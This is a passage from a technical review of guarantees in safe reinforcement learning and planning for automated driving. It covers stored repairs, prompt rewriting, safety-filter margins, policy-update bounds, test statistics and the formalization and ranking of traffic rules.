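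To check that the repairs did not worsen normal driving, the team loaded all 22 programs at once and ran 269 standard Apollo scenarios. The car completed 253, including all 244 that it had completed without the repairs, and accidents fell from nine to eight. Average speeds rose by 10% to 14% and peak acceleration increased, while the smallest distance to obstacles grew slightly. However, the team did not report how often the car obeyed traffic law in these scenarios, so a repair for one rule could have caused unnoticed violations of another.

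### Rewriting a language model's prompt

If a language model does the planning, engineers can also change its prompt without retraining it. Earlier work by Yang, Bhatt and colleagues used a model checker to rank a model's plans and then changed its weights. In *LAD-VF*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025) keep the model checker but change only the prompt. The loss is the share of specifications that a plan violates, so a plan that fails 3 of 15 has a loss of 0.2. A second language model reads the failures and writes criticism of the prompt, and a third uses the criticism to rewrite it. The team repeated this ten times, with 20 plans per round.

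The table shows the average share of specifications that the plans satisfied on test tasks for a small ground robot.

| Method | Specifications satisfied |
|---|---|
| Specifications pasted into the prompt | 1.3% |
| Hand-made examples in the prompt | 80.0% |
| LAD-VF | 86.0% |
| LAD-VF with hand-made examples | 95.0% |
| Fine-tuning the weights | 97.8% |

The abstract claims an improvement from 60% to over 90%, but in this comparison LAD-VF passes 90% only with hand-made examples. The number of specifications is also unclear. The paper gives it as 15, but a later table lists the same 86% for three specifications and 71% for ten.

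The optimized prompt transferred well to other robots. When the team replaced the task description and specifications but kept the rest of the prompt, compliance was 88% for an indoor delivery robot and 85% for a robot arm, compared with 90% for the original robot. The fine-tuned model's compliance fell from 90% to 63% for the delivery robot and 75% for the arm. With 20 tasks per robot, the smaller differences mean little, but the fall to 63% suggests that fine-tuning had fitted the model more closely to the original robot.

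Readable plans also make some mistakes easy to find. One sample plan in the paper turns right at a stop sign if there is no car from the left *or* no pedestrian, so when no car is coming, it would turn even with a pedestrian present. A reviewer can see that the "or" should be an "and", whereas the same mistake in a network's weights would show up only in its behaviour.

### Whether this is policy improvement

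Whether these methods improve the policy depends on what counts as the policy. If it is the neural network, none of them improves it. If it is the whole function from what the car observes to the path it drives, a stored μDrive rule does change it, because the car takes a different path the next time it encounters the same scene. The second definition is more useful for judging safety, since a pedestrian is affected by where the car goes, whichever component chose the path.

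Under that definition, REDriver changes the policy once, when engineers install it. After that, the car's handling of a junction improves only if Apollo itself changes. FixDrive changes the policy after each incident, using data from the car's own driving, so it is a form of online improvement between drives. The team calls it offline because each program is finished before the next drive. They tested it only in simulation.

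A stored repair still does not generalize as a network does. The rule for vehicles within 10 m applies whenever a vehicle is that close, even where the extra distance is unhelpful, and it does nothing at 11 m. It also does not cover similar dangers that its author did not describe. Retraining from corrections can improve driving in similar scenes, but its wider effects can also be harmful, as they were in Guan and Li's comparison. The LAD-VF prompt falls between a fixed rule and retraining, because a language model interprets it and can apply its wording to new tasks.

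Stored repairs also accumulate, and any two might conflict. Twenty-two programs form 231 pairs, and a thousand would form 499,500. Under μDrive's formal semantics, a new rule does not start if it would change a parameter value set by an active rule. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues describe a later rule as overriding an earlier one. The difference matters for the turning repair, which has no event to end it. Under a literal reading of the semantics, the repair's larger distances would stay in force for the rest of the drive and could block a later repair that needs different ones. A program with valid syntax can also be unsafe, since one μDrive action lets the planner ignore traffic signs. A manufacturer would therefore have to retest the whole collection whenever it added a rule, even though each rule is easy to read.

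### What carries over to end-to-end policies

Apollo suits these methods because it is modular. An end-to-end policy, a single trained network that turns camera images into a path or driving commands, usually has no following-distance setting for a μDrive rule to change. Engineers could train a network to accept such settings as inputs, but that would require changing the weights at least once. Prompt changes work only for policies that take text instructions.

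Path correction carries over more easily because REDriver already treats the planner as a black box. The correction needs a planned path to edit and a separate prediction of traffic and traffic lights. Many end-to-end networks output a path, but the prediction may have to come from another system.

In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) keep the driving network frozen and add a network that proposes changes to its planned path. A value model then estimates the long-term value of 20 candidate paths, and the car follows the one with the highest estimate. In 70 unseen scenes in a photorealistic simulator, this raised the driving score of UniAD, an existing end-to-end model, from 22.2 to 60.9 out of 100, and its route completion from 39% to 94%. The score was the same without the trained proposal network, so most of the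 gain in these scenes came from choosing well among candidates. The proposal network helped in ten scenes with deliberately aggressive road users, where the full method raised the score from 4.5 to 70.4.

These corrections are momentary, like REDriver's, but they are much harder to inspect. Lin and colleagues trained the value network on hand-weighted rewards for following the route, staying near the lane centre, avoiding collisions and keeping to a suitable speed. An engineer can see which path the network selected but not which rule made the others worse. Ranking the same paths by their STL robustness would show this, if the car could evaluate the rule's predicates for every path.

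## Which guarantees hold while the policy is learning

In research on shields, safety corrections and policy updates, a "guarantee" may mean that every action the car executes is safe, that the policy will satisfy the rule once it has finished learning, that no update will make the policy worse, or that tests have found a low rate of violations.

A car can have any one of these guarantees without the others. A sound shield restricts a half-trained policy to safe actions, but the same policy might soon crash without the shield. A policy that improves with every update may still run red lights, only less often than before. A policy with an excellent test record may drive badly after its next update.

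### What experience can show about the final policy

Ideally, a learner would come with a promise about its result. After a known number of trials, it would very probably return a policy whose chance of satisfying the rule is close to the best possible:

$$\Pr\big(V^{\hat\pi}\ge V^{*}-\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

Here $V^{\hat\pi}$ is the probability that the learned policy satisfies the formula, and $V^*$ is the highest probability any policy could achieve. The number of trials may grow with the number of states and actions and with the required precision, but it must not depend on anything else about the environment.

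Yang and colleagues prove that such a learner exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is decidable within a finite horizon, meaning that there is a number of steps after which the verdict on any drive is final. "Stopped for two steps" meets this condition, but "always" and "eventually" without a time limit do not. The theorem therefore excludes most of the traffic rules in the earlier sections, including the German stop rule, which begins with "always".

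The proof uses two environments that look the same for a long time. The learner starts in state $g$ and must eventually reach state $h$. State $q$ is a trap. Each action moves the learner out of $g$ with a small probability $p$ and otherwise leaves it there.

| | Action $a_1$ leads with probability $p$ to | Action $a_2$ leads with probability $p$ to |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | $h$ | $q$ |
| Environment 2 | $q$ | $h$ |

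A policy that always picks the right action is certain to reach $h$ because it can keep trying, while one that always picks the wrong action is certain to end up in the trap. Until the learner has left $g$ at least once, its data are the same in both environments, so it can only guess which action is right.

The probability of seeing the decisive transition in $N$ trials is at most $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in a million, this is about 9.5% for 100,000 trials. To be right 95% of the time, a learner needs at least 2.3 million trials for this $p$, and at least 2.3 billion if $p$ is one in a billion. Because $p$ is unknown, no number of trials fixed in advance is enough for every environment.

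"Never reach $q$" has the same difficulty. Suppose a car can pass a parked bus in two ways, one of which ends in a collision once in a million passes. After 100,000 passes without a collision, the recordings will probably not show which way is dangerous.

A time limit helps because a rare event has less opportunity to happen. The wrong action eventually leads to the trap in an endless drive, but the probability of this within 600 steps, or one minute at ten steps per second, is only 0.06% when $p$ is one in a million. A learner that guesses wrong is therefore still within 0.1 percentage points of the best policy. However, 0.06% per minute amounts to 600 collisions in a million one-minute drives. A fleet operator would need a much smaller $\varepsilon$, which would increase the number of trials again.

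Yang and colleagues also ran existing LTL learning algorithms in environments of this kind, lowering $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001. The number of trials the algorithms needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as $p$ fell.

### Ways around the theorem

The simplest solution is to put a time limit on every rule. "Always keep a safe distance" becomes decidable if it applies to one journey of at most an hour. Even then, the learner is only guaranteed to return a policy close to the best achievable. If the best policy obeys the rule on 97% of drives, the learner may return one that obeys it on 96%. The guarantee also doesn't restrict what the car does while it is learning.

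Designers can also supply knowledge about the environment, such as the minimum probability of any possible event. If that minimum is one in 10,000, about 23,000 trials are enough to distinguish the two environments above with 95% confidence. Yang and colleagues cite a learning algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues (2014) whose guarantee relies on such a minimum. In traffic, a minimum would be hard to defend, since nobody knows how low the probability can be that a child will run out from behind a parked bus.

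Bouton and colleagues assume much more, namely the whole transition model of their junction. A program starts with the states that already settle the formula and works backwards, repeating

$$P_{k+1}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_b P_k(s',b)$$

until the values stop changing. The result is the highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula after each action. It covers rules without a time limit, such as "never collide", because the probabilities come from the model and not from a finite number of trials. When no action meets the threshold, the car takes the one with the highest probability. The guarantee depends on the model being conservative, and the threshold has to allow for the error from dividing continuous positions and speeds into a grid.

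The paper concludes that the trained policy satisfies the formula at the chosen level, but the threshold alone does not ensure this. Each action's probability is calculated as if the car will drive as safely as possible afterwards. A policy that keeps choosing slightly risky actions can therefore meet the threshold every time and still miss the chosen level, because small risks add up, as they do with a probabilistic shield.

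Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. An algorithm by Ashok and colleagues (2019) runs within a time budget and then reports a proven bound on the gap between its policy and the best one. In the worst case, the reported bound is 1, which gives no information. Other researchers replace the LTL formula with a relaxed version that has a parameter similar to a discount factor. The relaxed version matches the original only as the parameter approaches its limit, so a guarantee for any fixed value applies to a slightly different rule.

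### How far the margin can fall behind a filter

A guarantee on executed actions can hold from the start of learning. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three levels of protection in their survey. Methods that put safety into the reward, or limit the average number of violations, impose only soft constraints, so the car can take any action while it learns. Probabilistic methods restrict the actions but sometimes allow an unsafe one. Methods with hard guarantees prevent every violation during and after training.

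Hard guarantees require the same assumptions as a precomputed shield: the car starts in a safe state, a safe action is available at every step, and the model covers everything relevant to safety. Even then, "safe" often means legally safe, so a collision that another driver makes unavoidable does not count as a violation.

Real vehicles never match their models exactly. For SOAR-Flow's filter, Li and colleagues show what happens when the model is slightly wrong. The filter requires every barrier value $h$, such as the spare clearance from an obstacle, to retain at least a fraction $\rho$ of its value in each predicted step. If the real value can fall short of this requirement by up to $e$ per step, then

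$$h_{t+1}\ge\rho\,h_t-e .$$

Applying this twice gives $h_2\ge\rho^2h_0-(1+\rho)e$, and after $t$ steps the errors add up to a geometric series:

$$h_t\;\ge\;\rho^t h_0-\frac{1-\rho^t}{1-\rho}\,e .$$

With no error, the margin never becomes negative. With $\rho=0.9$ and an error of up to 0.05 m per step, the guaranteed margin can fall to −0.5 m. The table shows the decline for a vehicle that starts with 2 m of spare clearance.

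| Step | 0 | 5 | 10 | 16 | 30 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed margin (m) | 2.00 | 0.98 | 0.37 | −0.04 | −0.39 | −0.50 |

At ten steps per second, an error of 0.05 m per step means misjudging the closing speed by 0.5 m/s. The guarantee of a positive margin is lost after 1.6 seconds. The decline stops at −0.5 m because the filter then requires the margin to recover to −0.45 m, and the error cancels that 0.05 m gain. These are worst-case values, since real errors would rarely all be towards the obstacle.

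The limit is $-e/(1-\rho)$, so a larger $\rho$ lets the margin fall further below zero. A value of 0.99 makes the vehicle approach obstacles more gradually than 0.9 does, but the guaranteed margin can fall to −5 m. With 0.5, it can fall only to −0.1 m, because the filter requires a faster recovery once the margin is negative. An engineer who knows $e$ can add the worst shortfall to the required clearance. With $\rho=0.9$, this would add 0.5 m on each side, which could prevent the vehicle from using a narrow street.

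Like the correctness proof for shields, the bound holds for any policy. It has four conditions:

- The vehicle starts in a safe state from which the filter can find an acceptable action.
- The filter finds an acceptable action at every later step.
- The model error never exceeds $e$.
- The claim covers only the moments at which the filter checks the vehicle, and not the time between them.

The second condition is the most demanding. A precomputed shield meets it by construction within its model, but the SOAR-Flow theorem assumes it. The filter's backup controller can keep the modelled vehicle safe, but an error may put the real vehicle in a state where the filter finds no acceptable action. A patch of ice would make this more likely and also increase $e$.

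The experiments suggest the conditions did not always hold. Even with the filter active, SOAR-Flow accumulated an average safety cost of 0.18 during simulated training, and value learning alone accumulated 18.2. On the real vehicle, the fixed filter and controller failed three of 20 trials on the held-out bend. A filter that met all the conditions, with barriers covering every hazard and negligible model error, should have prevented these costs and collisions.

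### Updates that should not make the policy worse

A filter can keep a car safe while its policy gets worse, so engineers may also want a guarantee for each update. Such a guarantee is hard to give because a new policy leads the car into different scenes. If the car starts pulling into smaller gaps, it will be close to other cars more often, in situations that are rare in the data recorded under the old policy.

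Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, bound the resulting error. Their starting point is the advantage $A_\pi(s,a)=Q_\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, which measures how much better an action is than the old policy's average behaviour in that state. From the advantages, one can predict the new policy's return $L_\pi(\pi')$, on the assumption that it visits the same states as the old policy. The true expected return $J(\pi')$ then satisfies

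$$J(\pi')\;\ge\;L_\pi(\pi')-\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D_{\max}(\pi,\pi'),$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute value. $D_{\max}$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies in any state. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical.

If the policy does not change, both sides equal the old return. An update that maximizes the right-hand side therefore cannot lower the expected return, and neither can a series of such updates. Methods of this kind keep the new policy inside a "trust region" around the old one.

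The guaranteed steps are tiny. For example, suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and in every state one has an advantage of 1 and the other of −1. With $\gamma=0.99$, the coefficient of $D_{\max}$ is 39,600. Raising the probability of the better action from 50% to $50\%+x$ has a predicted gain of $200x$ and a penalty of about $79{,}200x^2$. The update with the largest guaranteed improvement raises the probability to only 50.13%. This update is guaranteed to improve the return by at least 0.13 and actually improves it by about 0.25, while always choosing the better action would improve it by 100.

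For this reason, Schulman and colleagues replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the average KL divergence over the states that the old policy visits. They also estimate the advantages from samples. The proof does not cover this practical algorithm, although its policies usually improved from one update to the next in simulated walking and Atari games. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on training language models, still starts from the same theoretical bound.

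Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, later proved a bound for the average divergence. If the average is at most $\Delta$, one update can lower the expected return by no more than

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\Delta}\,\gamma\,\bar A}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\bar A$ is the largest average advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state. With $\Delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\bar A=1$, the possible loss is 1,400. The return in this example cannot change by more than 100, so the bound provides no information. It becomes informative only when $\Delta$ is below about 0.00005.

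An average also allows large changes in rare situations, which is a particular problem for driving. Suppose an update lowers the probability of emergency braking from 99% to 1% in a scene that accounts for one step in 100,000. The KL divergence in that scene is 4.5, but it adds only 0.000045 to the average. An update could therefore stay within a limit of 0.01 even if the car would almost never brake for pedestrians who step out suddenly.

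### Testing an update on recorded drives

Engineers can test the new policy on old data instead of limiting the size of the change. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the user choose a minimum expected return and an acceptable error probability $\delta$. A program uses one fifth of the recorded drives to find one candidate policy and the other four fifths to test it. If the test shows with confidence $1-\delta$ that the candidate meets the minimum, the program returns it. Otherwise, the program reports that it found no solution, and the old policy stays in use.

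The test drives need to be separate from the data used in the search, because a search over many policies would otherwise find one that looked good by luck. Testing even two candidates on the same data can double the error probability.

The candidate has not driven yet, so the program has to estimate its return from drives by the old policy. It multiplies each drive's return $R(\tau)$ by a weight that says how much more likely the candidate was to choose the recorded actions:

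$$\hat J(\tau)=R(\tau)\prod_t\frac{\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability and the candidate chooses the first one 60% of the time. After 20 such decisions, a drive that took the first action every time has a weight of about 38, and one that took the second every time has a weight of about 0.01. After 100 decisions, the largest weight is over 80 million. A few drives can then dominate the estimate, so the test needs very many drives to reach a firm conclusion.

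The old policy must also have varied its actions. If it always braked in a certain scene, its recordings contain no evidence about steering around the obstacle. The weights are then zero, the method underestimates the candidate, and the update will probably fail the test. This error is on the safe side, but to collect useful data, the car must vary its driving somewhat at random among other people.

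Thomas and colleagues tested the method on a grid world, on Mountaincar, and on choosing online advertisements. In Mountaincar, the strictest version needed 900 recorded attempts before it found an improvement. Versions that made additional statistical assumptions needed fewer, in some cases only 50. With an allowed error of 5%, the program wrongly approved a policy in less than 0.6% of cases in Mountaincar and never in the other two tasks. But in the experiments with repeated updates, the program reused earlier test data, so strictly speaking the proof covered only the period up to the first change of policy.

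The guarantee assumes that the environment stays the same. Thomas and colleagues note that companies often retrain advertising policies every day because their users change. Traffic changes too, and data from drives in a dry summer may poorly predict a policy's return in winter.

The error probability $\delta$ applies to each update separately. The original paper gave $2\delta$ as the upper bound on the chance of at least one bad update in a series, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to $k\delta$ for $k$ updates. With $\delta=5\%$, the bound reaches 100% after 20 updates. A manufacturer that updated weekly and wanted at most a 5% chance of a bad update in a year would have to set $\delta$ to about 0.1% for each update, which would require more data.

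An update is "bad" here if the new policy's return is below the chosen minimum. If the minimum stays at the original policy's return of 0.6, for example, an update that lowers the return from 0.9 to 0.7 can pass. To ensure that each policy is at least as good as the last, engineers would have to raise the minimum after every improvement.

### Better on average, worse on one rule

The trust-region bound and the test by Thomas and colleagues both concern expected return, so an update can pass while the car breaks one rule more often, even if, for example, the reward subtracts 1 for each violation.

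| Violations per drive | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Following too closely | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Failing to yield | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Total | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The return improves by 0.08 per drive, but the car now fails to yield three times as often. Both guarantees still hold because neither covers yielding.

Achiam and colleagues address this by giving each type of cost its own limit. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimization (CPO), looks for the highest predicted return among policies near the old one that also have predicted costs within every limit. The prediction can be wrong, so the true expected cost may exceed its limit $d_i$. They prove that

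$$J_{C_i}(\pi')\;\le\;d_i+\frac{\sqrt{2\Delta}\,\gamma\,\bar A_i}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\bar A_i$ is defined like $\bar A$, but for cost $i$. Suppose the new policy's next action never changes the expected number of violations by more than 0.01. With $\Delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the excess can still be 14 violations. A version with a steep penalty for any change keeps every cost within its limit in theory, but Achiam and colleagues consider its steps too small to be practical.

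Another possibility is to apply the high-confidence test to each rule separately, with a return of 1 for a drive that obeys the rule and 0 for one that does not. With 15 rules and weekly updates, there would be 780 tests a year, and keeping the total error probability at 5% would limit each test to about 0.006%. Rare violations would also require very large samples. Even so, separate tests would reveal an increase in failures to yield that a total across rules can hide.

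### What a clean test record shows

The most direct evidence about a policy comes from letting it drive and counting violations. If its true failure rate is $f$, the probability of $N$ successes in a row is $(1-f)^N$. For 20 trials, this probability is 5% when $f$ is about 14%. SOAR-Flow succeeded in all 20 trials on each of its two practice layouts, so at 95% confidence its failure rate on each layout could still be as high as about 14%.

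The same calculation works for temporal logic. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, Krasowski, Akella and colleagues draw $N$ test runs at random and record the lowest robustness. With confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$, a share of at least $1-\varepsilon$ of all runs will have at least that robustness. If the lowest value is positive, those runs obey the rule.

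They used this test on a small robot that had to avoid a moving obstacle by turning in a prescribed direction. They first tested a safe controller while adding small random disturbances to its commands, then let a policy learn to choose the disturbances, and finally tested the learned policy. The learned policy's lowest robustness in 50 runs was 0.221. This gives 92.3% confidence that it obeys the rule in at least 95% of cases.

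The final test was necessary because, during training, the robot increasingly selected disturbances at the edge of the permitted range, which random sampling rarely covers. The range was very small, at 0.002 m/s for speed and 0.01 rad/s for turning. This helps explain why the learned policy remained safe, but it left little room for improvement. Average robustness, which was also higher when the robot reached the goal quickly, rose only from 0.76 to 0.78.

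Demonstrating a much lower violation rate requires much more driving. If violations occur independently and at a constant rate, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million kilometres takes about three million kilometres without a violation. If one occurs, the required distance rises to about 4.7 million kilometres. The driving must also resemble what the car will do later, since three million kilometres on motorways provide little evidence about school streets.

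Frequent updates make this evidence hard to collect. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 50,000 km a year would take just over seven months to cover three million km. If the manufacturer updated the policy every month, each version would cover about 417,000 km. Even if a version had no violations over that distance, its true rate could still be as high as about seven per million km.

Kilometres driven before an update still provide evidence about the new policy, but the evidence is weaker. Engineers can run the new policy on the recorded scenes to find the points where it would have acted differently. If this happens once every 10,000 km, a record of three million kilometres contains 300 such points. A simulator can then continue the drive from each one. If no violation follows, most of the original evidence still applies, but it now also depends on how accurately the simulator predicts other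 people's reactions. If an update slightly changes almost every action, little of the record can be reused.

| Guarantee | What it assumes | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Every executed action is safe | A safe start, a bounded model error, and a filter that always finds an acceptable action | Ice or other conditions outside the model, or a state with no acceptable action |
| The final policy is close to the best one for the rule | A rule with a time limit, or reliable knowledge of the environment's probabilities | "Always" or "eventually" without a time limit, or events rarer than the designers assumed |
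| A trust-region update does not lower the expected return | Exact advantages and a very small change in every state | Estimates from samples, or a large change in a rare scene |
| A high-confidence update meets a minimum expected return | Unchanged traffic, varied recorded actions, and separate test data | A change of season or area, or many updates without a stricter error limit |
| Expected violations stay near a separate limit for each rule | The same policy changes and estimates as for a trust region, applied to each cost | Larger updates, for which the permitted excess is too high to be useful |
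| The violation rate is below a tested value | Independent, representative drives by the same policy | A new policy, or roads and traffic missing from the test |

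## Whether the rules and the perception behind them can be trusted

The guarantees in the previous section apply to formulas and returns, so they matter on the road only if the formula matches the traffic rule and the car evaluates it correctly. Supporters of specifications point out that anyone with the training can read a written rule and correct any mistakes they find, which is very hard to do with a reward that a network has learned. Critics reply that traffic law is vague and full of exceptions, and that a car applies it through sensors that sometimes fail. A policy may therefore get better at satisfying the formula without driving any better.

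### From legal text to formula

German traffic regulations generally require drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to be able to stop even if it brakes suddenly. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, give "maintaining safe distance" as an example of a concept too vague to monitor, because a car's behaviour is recorded as positions, speeds and accelerations. They therefore write the rule with the concept as a named predicate, then define that predicate in measurable terms. A theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies this second step and generates code for the monitor. The proof can show that the code matches the definition, but it cannot establish whether a court would accept that definition.

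For motorways, Maierhofer and colleagues drew their rules from the German regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, use a rule inspired by that work:

$$\mathsf G\big(\text{same lane}\wedge\text{in front}\wedge\neg\,\mathsf O_{[0,10]}\,\text{cut-in begins}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{safe distance}\big).$$

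The car must keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in during the last ten time steps.

Each part of the legal sentence required a decision. "Brakes suddenly" became a number in m/s², and such choices change the required gap at 20 m/s from about 7 m to about 40 m, as the first section showed. "As a rule" became an exception for cut-ins, which lasts 3 seconds in the version by Maierhofer and colleagues and 2 seconds here (ten steps of 0.2 seconds). A driver who restores the gap after 2.5 seconds therefore obeys the first formula but breaks the second. Neither exception covers other situations in which a court might excuse a short gap, such as a queue of cars setting off at a green light.

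The supporters are right that readers can find mistakes in such formulas. Halder and colleagues print the predicate for staying in lane as

$$\min\Big(\frac{d}{2}-\text{left},\;\text{right}-\frac{d}{2}\Big)\ge 0,$$

where $d$ is the lane width, and "left" and "right" are how far the car extends to each side of the reference path along the lane. A car 2 m wide in the middle of a 4 m lane extends 1 m each way. Its two margins are 1 m and −1 m, so it violates the rule while perfectly centred. The second term has the wrong sign. The car does return to its lane in the experiments, so the program presumably has the right one. The printed rule for ambulances also names a shift to the left, while in the experiment the car moves to the right.

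The incomplete coverage of traffic law is harder to fix. In 2020, *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* found no comprehensive set of formalized traffic rules in the literature. Five years later, Manas and colleagues still call encoding an entire traffic code arduous and note that researchers often start with a subset, such as motorway driving. A policy that learns from formal rules gets no feedback on traffic laws that haven't been formalized.

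### Translation by language models

Writing formulas takes expertise, but language models could do some of the work. Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, tested seven models on 500 expert-written requirements. The strong models translated about 89% of them correctly into STL on the first attempt, and a newer generation of models did no better. Ye and Yin attribute this limit to the task itself, because people leave out thresholds and time limits that no translator can recover from the text.

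Their method translates each formula back into plain language and asks the user whether that is what they meant. One test required a blackout blind to stay closed for the next 5 minutes. A small model wrote $\mathsf F_{[0,300]}\,\text{closed}$, which was translated back as the blind being closed at some point within 300 seconds. The user objected, and the model replaced $\mathsf F$ with $\mathsf G$. With such feedback, the strong models reached 98.0% to 99.2%. A model with 3 billion parameters improved from 17.6% to 48.0%, but one with 0.5 billion improved only from 6.8% to 7.8%. Most of the gain disappeared when a bare instruction to try again replaced the users' comments.

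The remaining errors add up over a traffic code. If each of 100 rules independently has a 99.2% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is 55%. Ye and Yin also use only formulas about the future, but the stop-sign rule and the cut-in exception both use the operator "once in the past".

The method also relies on the user to know what the requirement means. Someone who wants a blind closed can say what they mean, but an engineer who approves a restated traffic rule is interpreting a law that other people made. The engineer can use feedback to catch an "eventually" that should be an "always", but not to find out whether the law allows 2 or 3 seconds after a cut-in.

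### A solid line and a broken-down van

Correct formulas can still conflict. If a van has broken down in the car's lane and the line beside it is solid, the car cannot both pass the van and stay in its lane. Sometimes the law resolves the conflict. Rule 129 of the UK Highway Code, for example, lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if this is necessary and the road is clear. Where the law has no such exception, or nobody has formalized it, engineers have to decide which rule takes priority.

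Halder and colleagues work through a similar scene but don't specify the type of line. They rank avoiding a collision first, making progress second and staying in lane third. Each rule has a few levels of violation, where 0 means the path satisfies the rule.

| Path | Collision (0–1) | Lack of progress (0–6) | Leaving the lane (0–3) | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
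| Pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass without returning, with slightly more progress | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in the lane behind the vehicle | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

A strict order, also called a lexicographic order, ranks paths the way a dictionary orders words. The collision column comes first, progress only breaks ties, and the lane rule applies only if the paths are still tied. The car therefore passes the stopped vehicle and returns to its lane. If staying in lane ranked above progress, the car would wait behind the vehicle until someone removed it.

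A weighted sum can reach either result. Suppose collisions have a very large weight, each level of lost progress has a weight of 1 and each level of leaving the lane has a weight of $w$. The total is then $1+w$ for passing and returning and 5 for waiting, so the car crosses the line if $w$ is below 4. In a scene where the total for waiting is only 3, it crosses if $w$ is below 2. With $w=3$, the car would cross in the first scene and wait in the second.

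Halder and colleagues criticize weights because this dependence on the scenario makes them hard to tune. It can also be useful, since a long delay is a better reason to cross a line than a short one. The car would cross for either delay under a strict order that ranks progress above staying in lane. However, the law doesn't determine what $w$ should be.

### Making a strict order workable

A strict ranking of rules can also be too sensitive to small differences. If one path violates the more important rule by 3.005 and another by 3.006, the first ranks higher even if it violates the next rule by 100 and the second violates it by only 2. Halder and colleagues avoid this by grouping violations into levels. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h can count as the same level, while exceeding it by 10 km/h counts as a higher one.

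Levels also make it possible to turn the whole order into one number. In the example it is

$$32\times\text{collision}+4\times\text{lack of progress}+\text{leaving the lane}.$$

The worst lane violation carries a penalty of 3, which is less than the penalty for one level on the progress rule. The worst combination of the two lower rules carries a penalty of $6\times4+3=27$, which is less than the penalty for a collision. The formula is a weighted sum whose weights follow from the number of levels. Chang and colleagues score drives in a similar way, giving each broken rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it.

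Engineers still have to choose where each level begins, and their choice can change the result. The third path in the table makes more progress than the second but ranks lower because both fall into the same progress level.

The team tested its planner with 12 rules in 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. The conventional approach optimizes one rule at a time and keeps the results for the more important rules fixed. That approach found no feasible plan in 51.3% of the scenarios and took 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.38 seconds for the new method. When both methods found a plan, the plans were nearly equal in quality. But 0.38 seconds is still longer than the 0.2-second time step, so the planner would have to be about twice as fast to replan at every step on a real road. The tests compare how well programs minimize a given cost, so they provide no evidence that the order of the rules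 is right.

Halder and colleagues want a safety operator or an automatic verification system to approve the planner's deliberate rule violations. If approval does not come, they want the car to perform a fail-safe manoeuvre.

A learned policy could use such an order as its reward. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies* (2022) describes how to turn a hierarchy of rules into a single differentiable reward that preserves their ranking. This would avoid the equal weights in the Highway Code reward of Dagda and colleagues, but the wide range of the reward's values is a problem. In the 12-rule planner, a collision weighs $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, times as much as the smallest delay to the schedule. The single-precision numbers common in neural network training have 24 significant bits, so rounding would often erase a difference in a minor rule. A planner can compare exact integers,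 so this version of a strict order is better suited to choosing between finished plans than to training a network.

### When other drivers may do different things

A ranking of plans is reliable only if the traffic prediction it uses is accurate. Halder and colleagues assume that other vehicles keep their current velocity. In a simulated junction, an impatient driver showed no sign of moving, so the automated car planned to cross. The driver then cut in front, and the automated car had to brake hard.

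*Efficient Hybrid Hard--Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (2026) considers several possible behaviours of another vehicle at once, such as yielding and going ahead, because planning only for the most likely behaviour can be unsafe and always planning for the worst can delay the car unnecessarily. The method combines hard requirements with soft penalties so that it need not trade safety off against minor traffic rules. *Autonomous Driving with Priority-Ordered STL Specifications under Multimodal Uncertainty* (2026) handles the same kind of uncertainty with specifications ranked by priority.

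With a strict order, someone has to decide how to treat a collision that is possible but unlikely. If any chance of a collision outranks all progress, the car may never pass the van, because an oncoming driver could always speed up. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, weigh the risks instead:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(z_t)\Big],$$

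where $z_t$ combines the traffic scene with the states of the rules' automata, and $c$ is a cost that experts set for each kind of violation.

For example, suppose crossing the line has an immediate penalty of 1, a collision has a penalty of 1,000, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A 0.1% chance of a collision ten steps ahead adds about 0.35 to the risk, and the same chance three steps ahead adds about 0.73. If the engineers accept a total risk of up to 1.5 to get past the van, the car goes in the first case (1.35) and waits in the second (1.73).

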